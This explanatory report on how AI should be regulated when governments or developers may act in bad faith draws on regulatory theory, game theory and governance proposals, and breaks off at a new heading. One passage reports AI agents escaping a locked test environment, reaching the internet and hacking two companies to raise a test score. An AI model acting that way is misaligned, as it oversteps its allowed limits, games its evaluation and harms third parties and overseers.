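# Should AI be regulated, and how, when governments or companies may be hostile?

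## Who regulates AI, and what it means for an actor to be adversarial

AI regulation consists of the laws, official orders and international agreements that governments use to try to control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It is growing quickly. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

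Arguments about AI regulation usually assume that somebody means well, whether the government that enforces the rules, the companies that obey them, or the states that sign a treaty. It is harder to judge whether the rules are worth having, and what they should contain, when any of these parties may be acting in bad faith and nobody can be sure which.

### The parties and the kinds of rule

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Very few firms make those chips. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 per cent. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon,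 Microsoft and Google, rent out compute. They bill by usage, so they already measure what each customer consumes, and they can cut a customer off at once. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications built on them.

A regulator is a body, usually part of a government, that makes or enforces rules. The regulated party is whoever the rules bind, which may be a company, a government agency or a whole state. Rival states, above all the United States and China, each regulate their own companies and share no regulator.

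The rules themselves come in a handful of kinds:

- Disclosure duties oblige a developer to publish or report facts about its models. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework.
- Licensing forbids an activity until an official approves it. Some researchers want governments to license training runs above a set amount of compute.
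- Liability makes a company pay for harm after the event, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to prevent the harm.
- Bans on uses leave the technology legal and prohibit particular things people do with it. Nearly all US states forbid sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent, and some cities forbid their own agencies to use facial recognition.
- Export controls require a government licence before anyone sends goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since late 2022 and has changed them several times.
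- Treaties are promises that states make to each other, for instance to test certain systems or to refrain from building them.

### What makes an actor adversarial

An adversarial actor is a party that would break, exploit or misuse a rule whenever it expects to gain by doing so. The definition is about what a party is disposed to do, so it can fit a company that has obeyed every rule for ten years because inspectors were watching. It applies to officials as much as to firms.

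An actor can be adversarial without malice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines malicious use by the intention to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A developer that fakes a test result to release a product sooner is adversarial in the sense used here, even if it wishes nobody any harm.

Such a developer breaks a rule if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If an early release is worth $20 million, a fine of $1 million will not deter the developer even if detection is certain, but a fine of $100 million will once the chance of detection passes one in five. In practice, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, according to research on crime that Curl and Rozenshtein cite.

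Incompetence and honest disagreement can both look like hostility from outside. An incompetent regulator may approve a dangerous model because its staff cannot test it properly. More money and better testers would fix that, but the same money would make a hostile regulator more effective. In an honest disagreement, an official may hold back a model because they sincerely believe it is dangerous, while the developer sincerely believes it is safe. New evidence might lead them to agree.

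Self-interest is the hardest to distinguish from hostility. A self-interested company lobbies openly against a costly rule and looks for the cheapest lawful way to comply, but it does comply, even where it could probably get away with cheating. It becomes hostile once it treats fines as just another business expense.

Fear can also make a party defect from an arrangement it would have liked to keep. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated this with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. The hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who prefers venison may still chase the rabbit because he misunderstands the plan, cannot control an impulse, or suspects that another hunter is about to do so first. A developer that drops its safety tests because it expects its competitors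 to drop theirs is in the same position. Brundage and colleagues distinguished such "race to the bottom" dynamics from malicious use because a race can cause harm without any malicious actor.

Uncertainty about what a party intends also differs from uncertainty about what it can do, because capabilities can mostly be counted or tested. Inspectors can count chips, satellite images show some large data centres, and testers can measure how well a model writes malicious code. A regulator's powers are even easier to establish when published law sets them out, since anyone can look up whether an official may block a release.

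Knowing what an actor can do with AI is not enough to establish what it intends, because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military or harmful uses. A model that finds security flaws for a company that wants to repair them will find the same flaws for a thief. Capabilities are also not always visible. States conceal military strength, and as more efficient training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, chip counts become a poorer guide to what a developer can do.

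### One rule in four cases

A rule might require developers to submit every new frontier model to the government for testing before release. A 2026 US order sets out a similar but nominally voluntary process, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). The regulator and the developer may each be trustworthy or hostile. "Trustworthy" here means only "not adversarial", so a trustworthy party can still make mistakes.

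| | Developer trustworthy | Developer hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator trustworthy | The developer submits the real model. Testers look for faults that both sides want to fix. The price is some delay. | The developer submits a doctored model or hides results. The duty protects the public as far as testers can detect this. |
| Regulator hostile | An official stalls or refuses a sound model in order to punish a critic or extract a favour. | The two fight over the approval or trade it. If they trade, the public gets an official assurance that means nothing. |

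The duty does some good even when everyone is honest. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) pointed out that outsiders often have difficulty judging whether a developer acts on its stated principles. Those outsiders include competitors, who may cut corners because they cannot tell whether the developer is doing the same. An independent test gives them all some evidence.

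The duty to have models tested by outsiders before release is most useful when the regulator is trustworthy and the developer is not. Without it, the developer could release a dangerous model before anyone outside the company had examined it. Its usefulness then depends on the testers' skill and on whether they can tell that the model they are testing is the one the company will release.

Now suppose the duty stays the same but the regulator is hostile. A developer whose chief executive has criticised the government submits a sound model. An official can punish the company without rejecting the model, by leaving the file in a queue while a friendlier competitor releases its own product and letting the company work out why. The same duty that protected the public from a reckless developer now gives an official leverage over a critic.

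Writers with quite different politics see this danger. Curl and Rozenshtein note that officials with broad authority to cut off companies' computing resources might target firms the governing party dislikes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses an earlier warning that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that informal review powers with few checks let a US administration retaliate against an AI company when it wishes. These arguments describe what officials could do but don't establish how often they do it. The leverage they describe comes from discretion, meaning an official's freedom to decide a case without fixed, published criteria. A duty with a published pass mark and a deadline leaves officials less discretion, including over how long a company waits.

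When a developer and the official regulating it are both hostile, they may trade a quick approval for a favour. This resembles regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they bind, but is cruder. The result may be worse than having no rule, because people who would have been wary of an untested model will trust it once an official has approved it.

Whether the duty is worth having depends on how likely each case is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the duty is worth +1 when both parties are trustworthy, +6 when only the developer is hostile, −8 when only the regulator is hostile, and −2 when both are. Suppose too that the developer has a 30 per cent chance of being hostile, whatever the regulator is like. The duty then has an expected value of about +1.6 if the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and about −1.0 if that chance is 40 per cent. The value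 turns negative at about 29 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on what the duty does in every case and still disagree about enacting it, because they disagree about who is likely to be running the government.

### Why intentions are hard to read

Intentions are private, and actors often gain by hiding them. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this is one of two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. Leaders know their own strength and resolve better than anyone else, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting them. In AI regulation, the incentive is usually to look harmless. Developers will praise testing whether they plan to comply with it or evade it, and an official who means to use the duty against critics will describe it as a safety measure.

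Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, meaning actions that a hostile party would find too burdensome to fake. Giving inspectors permanent access to a data centre is a stronger signal than promising to cooperate with them, because a promise is easy to make, while access is a substantial burden, especially for a company with something to hide.

Even costly signals do not always change how leaders judge another state's intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's. The evidence best fitted the view that leaders attend selectively, often relying on their prior beliefs and on vivid impressions from personal meetings. They may explain away costly gestures that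 do not fit. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to what they were used to counting, such as weapons.

Scholars still disagree about how much states can learn about each other's intentions. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responds to that argument. The dispute matters less for AI rules than it might seem, because a regulator can set a rule without being certain what a developer intends. But it would be unwise to choose a rule that works only if the regulator's guess is right.

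Intentions also change, or new people take over. Jervis wrote that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." In the US, a developer that formed a view of its regulator in 2024 would have had to revise it twice by June 2026. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the Biden administration was about to make developers report their safety test results to the government. A year later, President Trump rescinded the order behind that requirement within hours of taking office, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). The new administration had promised to stay out of the industry's way, but by June 2026 *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios) was describing case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

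*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) formally models how a change of government affects oversight of the government's own use of AI in administration. One government designs the oversight procedures, and a successor, which is autocratic with probability δ, inherits them. The designers have to choose the procedures before they know who the successor will be. Anyone who drafts a pre-release testing duty is in the same position, so they have to consider who might enforce it later as well as whether today's regulator is trustworthy.

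### Laws within a state and treaties between states

A government can enforce its domestic rules. If a developer skips a required test, a regulator can fine it and a court can order it to stop. Enforcement may still fail, since it takes an agency with legal authority, technical expertise and a budget. The power over developers that makes enforcement possible also makes a hostile regulator dangerous.

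Fearon observes that within a well-ordered state, the threat of reprisal from a central government makes organised violence a very risky strategy, but no agency can credibly make that threat to states. If two rival states sign a treaty under which each tests its own frontier models before release, each is both regulator and regulated party. A government that wants its companies to win can sign the treaty and tell its testers to approve the models without scrutiny.

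Whether such a treaty can hold depends partly on what each side wants most. If both prefer mutual testing to every other outcome, they are in a Stag Hunt, and only distrust can prevent cooperation. If each would most like to skip testing while the other side tests, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round the rational choice is to cheat whatever the other side does. Jervis notes that this no longer holds when the game repeats indefinitely, because each side then has future cooperation to lose.

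Jervis argues that distrust between states depends most on how much harm a state would suffer if it kept its word and the other cheated. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, but one that expects ruin may cheat first. American officials disagreed about this harm when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Similarly, people who disagree about an AI treaty often disagree about how much harm a rival could do with a few months' lead.

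Some agreements can work without an enforcer. Fearon argues that the lack of one does little by itself to explain war, since war is costly and there is nearly always some bargain that both sides would prefer. Private information can block that bargain, and so can what Fearon calls a commitment problem, where a party would have an incentive to go back on the terms later. An AI treaty faces both. Inspectors could reduce the information problem by finding hidden training runs. The commitment problem can remain even if each side sees everything the other does, because a state that pulls ahead may then have good reason to leave.

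## What theories of regulation assume about motives

Anyone who proposes a rule has to guess how officials will use it and how regulated firms will respond. The main theories of regulation start from different assumptions about both.

### Regulation for the public or for the industry

Public-interest theory treats regulation as a remedy for market failure. Markets fail when, for example, producers do not pay for the harm their products do to others, or when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. The theory assumes that the regulator can work out the right correction and wants to make it. It does not assume that companies care about anything but profit, because a well-chosen tax or standard makes the harmful choice unprofitable.

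An AI developer might earn all the revenue from releasing a model early but bear little of the damage if criminals use it to attack hospital computers. The regulator this theory assumes would delay the release until its benefits exceeded the expected damage.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler (1971) complained that this "idealistic view" was deeply embedded among economists. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His article became the classic statement of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in it.

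Stigler assumes that everyone involved in regulation acts out of self-interest. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. In return the industry wants the state to use its power to coerce, which can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Voters could in principle refuse this bargain, but each loses too little from it to make the subject worth studying. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took from fellow economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than a scattered mass of consumers.

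His main illustration was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. He also found that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, to 7,000.

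Stigler's statistical analysis of state truck weight limits fitted his theory well, but he conceded that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust". A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, takes a less absolute view. He argues that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large, established firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). His examples include US drug approval, whose costs large companies bear far more easily than small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed. A testing duty for AI could likewise make models safer and drive out small developers. Evidence that a rule benefits large developers therefore does not show whether it also benefits the public.

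Public choice, the school of thought that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), assumes that voters, legislators and officials have the same mix of motives as buyers and sellers, including self-interest. An official may want a larger budget, a promotion or a later job in the industry. These motives do not make the official an enemy of the public, since someone whose career depends on catching dangerous products has a selfish reason to catch them.

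The regulator can also take the initiative. Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can profit by threatening an industry with a costly rule and then accepting payment to drop it. Stigler's theory allowed for this, since he described the state as "a potential resource or threat to every industry". He expected a party without effective rivals to charge more for protective laws. He thought it useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the industry they regulated. He wrote that the remedy was to change their political support and stop rewarding them for serving the industry.

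### Persuading firms before punishing them

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite took a more hopeful view of firms in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted regulators to begin gently and to become harsher only when a firm failed to respond. Their enforcement pyramid has six levels, from the bottom up:

1. An inspector explains the rule and tries to persuade the firm to fix the problem.
2. The regulator sends a formal warning.
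3. The regulator imposes a civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. The state brings a criminal prosecution.
5. The regulator suspends the firm's licence.
6. The regulator revokes the licence, which closes the business.

The regulator moves back down once the firm cooperates. The levels narrow towards the top because most cases should end in persuasion. Severe penalties matter even in those cases, because a manager who knows the regulator can close the firm has a reason to listen to the inspector. The approach draws on John Scholz's analysis of enforcement as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does well by cooperating at first and retaliating if the other cheats.

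Regulators have too few staff to prosecute many firms, so they need persuasion to work on most of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency has 1,000 working days a year and oversees 200 firms. If a persuasive visit takes two days and a prosecution takes 100, visiting every firm leaves enough time for six prosecutions. If 3 per cent of firms still refuse to comply, the agency can prosecute them all. If 20 per cent refuse, most of them will escape prosecution, and the other firms will notice. There are few frontier developers, which eases this problem, but each can afford a long legal fight.

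Ayres and Braithwaite argued that hostile firms would exploit a regulator who relied only on persuasion, but that a regulator who punished first would lose the goodwill of firms that meant to comply. They also saw that friendly contact between inspectors and firms could lead to capture, so they proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the right to bring enforcement cases themselves.

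Two other conditions are harder to meet in AI. The regulator must be able to tell whether the firm has changed its behaviour, and society must be able to survive the early breaches. Gradual escalation is a poor defence against a developer whose first serious violation is to release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The pyramid also depends on the regulator's judgement of who is cooperating. A hostile official can declare a critic uncooperative and move up to a harsher penalty.

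Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984) had already argued that regulators should match their methods to a firm's reasons for breaking the rules. They described three types:

| Type of firm | Why it breaks a rule | How the regulator should act |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | It expects to gain more than it risks in penalties. | Like a police officer, with strict inspection and penalties that deter. |
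| Principled | It normally obeys the law but thinks this rule, or the way officials apply it, is unreasonable. | Like a politician, by explaining the rule, listening and sometimes changing it. |
| Incompetent | Its managers do not understand the rule or cannot control their staff. | Like a consultant, with advice and training. |

Only the calculating firm is adversarial in this report's sense. A regulator that mistakes an incompetent firm for a calculating one will fine it without getting the problem fixed, and a regulator that makes the opposite mistake will offer advice to a firm that is breaking the rules on purpose. A calculating developer will therefore try to pass off a deliberate breach as an oversight or an honest disagreement.

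### Designing for the worst case

If officials and firms can disguise their motives, it may be safer to design rules as if those motives were bad. The best-known version of this advice is David Hume's knave maxim, from *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). Hume wrote that in designing a system of government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only private interest. Otherwise, he argued, citizens' liberty and property depend on their rulers' goodwill, which he considered no security at all.

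Hume called the maxim that everyone is a knave true in politics but "false in fact", and explained the difference by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains individuals, but members of a party can count on their own side's approval for whatever serves the party. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest ones. The same reasoning applies to a company's board, which decides by majority and whose members may praise each other for protecting the share price.

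Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan turned the maxim into an economic argument in the 1980s. According to *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001), the argument's central assumption is that harm grows disproportionately as behaviour departs from the ideal. If so, anyone who designs a rule around the average official will underestimate the harm officials do.

Suppose each official's tendency to abuse power is scored from 0 to 10, and the harm an official does equals the square of that score. If every official scores 5, the average harm is 25. If half score 0 and half score 10, the average score is still 5, but the average harm is 50, all of it done by the officials who score 10. If harm were proportional to the score, the average score would be enough to predict the average harm.

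Brennan and Buchanan added that power attracts people who intend to use it. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be whoever planned to exploit it most fully. Offices with wide discretion may likewise attract people who plan to exploit them, so a designer should not assume that officeholders resemble the general population.

People usually make these arguments to limit governments, but they apply to developers too. If one reckless company can do far more damage than ten slightly careless ones, a rule designed for the average developer will also be too weak. This is a reason to give bad cases more weight than their frequency alone would suggest, though not to ignore every case except the worst. The arguments do not show whether governments or developers are the greater danger.

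Robust political economy is the study of how well institutions work when the people in them are selfish and also lack the knowledge to make good decisions. Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson set out the approach in 2004, and Mark Pennington developed it in *Robust Political Economy* (2011). For a licensing agency, the test is how well it works when its staff misunderstand the models and its director wants to please a donor. An institution is robust if errors come to light and people can correct them or go elsewhere.

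Pennington concluded that markets and a limited state pass this test best. The comparison is fair only if the market faces the same conditions, including developers that hide defects and customers who cannot detect them. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* suggests a less partisan way to use the approach, arguing that a solution's efficiency depends less on whether it is regulation, courts or private arrangements than on features such as whether power is centralised and whether anyone can contest it. On that view, a licensing agency whose refusals can be appealed quickly may be safer than a private certifier with no competitors.

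### Do rules made for knaves produce knaves?

Bruno Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, objects that rules based on distrust can produce more of the bad behaviour they are meant to prevent. Many people obey rules partly because they think it right. If the law treats them as cheats, they may lose that motive and comply only when they expect to be caught.

Frey and his co-authors describe two psychological processes by which outside rules can weaken people's own motivation. When people feel that a rule controls them, they stop regarding the behaviour as their own choice and rely on the rule instead. They may also feel that the authorities do not recognise their good intentions or competence, which hurts their self-esteem and makes them less willing to cooperate. The effect can spread to areas that the rule does not cover. However, interventions that people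 find supportive, or helped decide, can strengthen their motivation.

A penalty can change how people see the act it punishes. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service, much as a hostile company treats fines as a business expense.

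Frey and colleagues' evidence on constitutions comes from Swiss tax data for 1965, 1970 and 1978. They compared cantons where citizens could vote directly on many laws with cantons that left decisions to representatives. After controlling for income, tax rates, audits and penalties, they found that the share of income people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons in the most directly democratic cantons, and about four points above it in the purely representative ones. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of the penalty had a statistically significant effect.

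The comparison supports the idea that participation encourages compliance, but it is weaker evidence that strict rules destroy virtue. Cantons with more honest taxpayers may have been more willing to trust them with direct votes. The behavior of Swiss taxpayers is also only limited evidence of how AI companies would respond. A company may have no civic virtue to lose, but its engineers do. If a reporting rule treats them as suspects, they may fill in the required form and stop volunteering concerns it doesn't cover.

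Experiments support crowding-out more generally. A survey that Frey co-wrote found evidence of both crowding out and crowding in, and concluded that these effects can sometimes outweigh the ordinary effect of a reward or penalty. In a laboratory experiment by Bohnet, Frey and Huck, people kept contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was moderate. If that holds for AI rules, occasional inspections with modest fines could be the worst choice, because they signal distrust without deterring a determined cheat.

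*In defense of knavish constitutions* disputes the objection more directly, arguing that politics itself turns people into knaves, whatever the constitution assumes about them, and that constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. Frey himself wants a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation that still conveys basic trust in citizens and politicians. Routine inspections of every frontier developer would fit that description better than a law that presumed each of them guilty until proven innocent.

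### Why the best level of abuse may not be zero

Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar, accepts that officials will abuse power but questions how much the law should do to stop them. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) and *Optimal Abuse of Power* (2015), he argues that precautions against abuse create other risks. They may fail to stop the abuse, make it worse, or weaken the state's ability to deal with other dangers. A weak government also leaves private parties freer to abuse their power. Vermeule points out that the people who built the modern American administrative state worried about private abuse as well as abuse by officials.

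He concludes that a constitution should aim for the best overall balance of risks, which will usually mean tolerating some abuse of power. A city could end police misconduct by abolishing its police, for example, but few residents would consider that an improvement. It is more sensible to add safeguards until the next one would do more harm than it prevents.

Suppose officials misuse an AI testing duty four times a year, and each misuse does one unit of harm. Publishing the test criteria prevents three of the misuses but does one unit of harm through delay and paperwork. Requiring a full trial before any refusal would prevent the fourth but do five units of harm, because dangerous models would stay on sale during the trial. The best policy is then to publish the criteria, not require trials, and tolerate one misuse a year.

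This reasoning depends on a rough estimate of how often officials will abuse a power and how much harm they will do. If they wrongly delay a release, the harm is limited and a court can later compensate for it. If they use the power to silence opponents and stay in office, they may disable the courts and elections that would have corrected them. Brennan and Buchanan's point about disproportionate harm matters most in this second case. Vermeule's approach allows strict precautions where the balance of risks supports them, so the two views conflict less over irreversible abuses than over ordinary ones.

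Hume took a similar view in the essay that contains the knave maxim. Critics of the British Crown complained that it influenced members of parliament by handing out offices. Hume replied that some such influence was necessary to preserve the constitution, and that the critics should have asked how much influence was dangerous. He did not defend private bribery.

### Assumptions in writing on AI governance

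Proposals for AI rules also rely on assumptions about motives and ability, and some of their authors openly question these assumptions. The four works below, from 2024 to 2026, are examples and do not represent the whole field.

Some proposals assume that developers want to comply. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that human compliance staff will not keep up with large, constantly changing AI systems. They propose one program, the Inspector, to check a system against the law and another, the Mechanic, to fix any violations. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost.

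Marino and Lane treat compliance mainly as a problem of cost, speed and scale, so their design best suits developers who are willing to comply. A hostile developer could give the Inspector false information and pass the inspection. Marino and Lane partly anticipate this. They warn that some information may come from untrusted sources, such as outside suppliers of training data, and say that checking it without direct access is an open problem. They also suggest that an outside auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector.

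Even a truthful developer may not know what its model can do. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two co-authors, 2025) argues that rules requiring audits and impact assessments have assumed that developers can evaluate a system meaningfully before releasing it. That assumption was reasonable for a program with one task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, because developers could compare its predictions with known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its behaviour changes with its instructions and any further training. The paper therefore recommends regulating uses and their effects. Unreliable tests also help a dishonest developer, because they make it harder to prove that a reassuring result was a lie.

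In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine whether regulators could carry out the four most common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They find no US agency with the position and resources to audit AI systems. Relying on outside auditors would mean trusting them to be independent and accurate, and both are notoriously hard to ensure.

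Somebody has to pay to check the information companies disclose, even though the companies collect it themselves. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labeling. After federal agencies gave up random sampling, congressional auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

Government agencies have also been unreliable in reporting their use of AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used it did so. US Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI, and it appeared in the public list only after academics pointed out the omission. An outsider could not easily tell whether this was evasion or an honest disagreement about what counts as AI.

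Guha and colleagues expect AI developers, especially foreign ones, to evade licensing, and warn that established companies could use it to their advantage. They also cite a historical account in which licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies in unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in those trades. A policy brief on the same research, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that setting up the agency and standards needed for AI licensing would take months, if not years.

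These findings undermine any proposal that assumes a capable agency and truthful firms. They are less relevant to a government that is capable and hostile, which could easily pass a test of feasibility. Guha and colleagues set aside whether Congress would pass the necessary laws and how regulators would handle political constraints. Their recommendations include systems for reporting harmful incidents and oversight of private auditors, and they advise against creating a single new agency for AI.

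Private regulators might supply the expertise that governments lack. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum level of risk, and license competing private firms to turn these into technical requirements. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms. A hostile developer would look for the most lenient one, and Hadfield says the plan's integrity "rests entirely" on the government's capacity to detect lax firms and revoke their licences. She also argues that capture is probably no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, because a firm that sells leniency risks losing its whole business.

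Hadfield doubts that courts will keep up with AI without new arrangements. A lawsuit needs an identifiable defendant, but an AI agent acting on its own may sign a contract or cause a loss without revealing who sent it. She would therefore require agents to register, so that claimants could find a responsible person or company.

She also wants developers to register their frontier models and to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. This would help if a model turned out to be dangerous, but an official could use the same power against a company that had criticised the government. Requiring a court to approve each suspension would make such misuse harder, but would also leave a dangerous model in use for longer.

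## The case for AI rules, and the objection that rivals will ignore them

The standard argument for AI rules does not need anyone to mean well. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can seriously harm people who neither build it nor buy it.
2. Safeguards against that harm take money or time, and the developer that adopts them bears the cost.
3. Competitors gain by skipping them.
4. So developers will adopt enough safeguards only if a rule binds them all.

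An incident in July 2026 supports the premise about harm. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

The premises about cost and competition hold for some safeguards more than others. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger protections to keep people from getting its models' help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards more capable models will need might be impossible without collective action. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's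 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that the overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Two developers and a fine

Suppose developers A and B each start with profits of 10 and decide whether to adopt a safeguard that costs 3. If only one adopts it, the other reaches the market first and takes 2 of the adopter's profits. A developer that skips the safeguard has accidents that cost it 2, its competitor 2 (because customers lose trust in the whole industry) and the public 6. These figures are invented.

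| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A earns 7, B earns 7, the public loses nothing | A earns 3, B earns 10, the public loses 6 |
| A skips | A earns 10, B earns 3, the public loses 6 | A earns 6, B earns 6, the public loses 12 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by skipping the safeguard. The same is true for B, so both skip it and each earn 6, although each would have earned 7 if both had adopted it. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A conscientious developer that adopts the safeguard anyway earns only 3, and may lose the market to a less scrupulous competitor.

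Suppose a regulator fines offenders 8 and catches half of them, so that skipping costs an extra 4 on average. If B adopts, A earns 7 by adopting and 6 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 3 by adopting and 2 by skipping. Adopting is now better in both cases, so both developers adopt and nobody pays a fine.

Any expected fine above 3 has this effect. But if the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 30, which is three times what either developer started with and more than it could pay. The regulator also has to treat both developers alike. If it enforces the rule only against A, A earns 3 and B earns 10, and A would have been better off with no rule.

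Both developers in this example would welcome an even-handed rule because they suffer from each other's accidents, but real developers may not welcome one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round and compete for a final prize. Each company earns 2 per round if both choose unsafe development and 1 if both choose safe development. If nothing can go wrong, both prefer the unsafe race, so there is no dilemma for a rule to solve.

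The game becomes a dilemma when unsafe choices carry a risk of losing everything. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, the prize is 100 and the average race lasts nine rounds. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 each, which is half the prize plus 1 for each round. Two that never play safe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety gives both companies a higher expected score once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that, they have no reason to ask for a rule, even if outsiders badly need one.

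At the other extreme, firms may slow down without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the result depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

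This weakens the claim that only a binding rule can secure safeguards. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they may race at a level of risk the public would never accept. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A duty to disclose internal capabilities could therefore help firms restrain themselves without any official limiting how fast they develop AI.

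In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

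A signature commits the signer to little, however. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" but fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

### Two states and no fine

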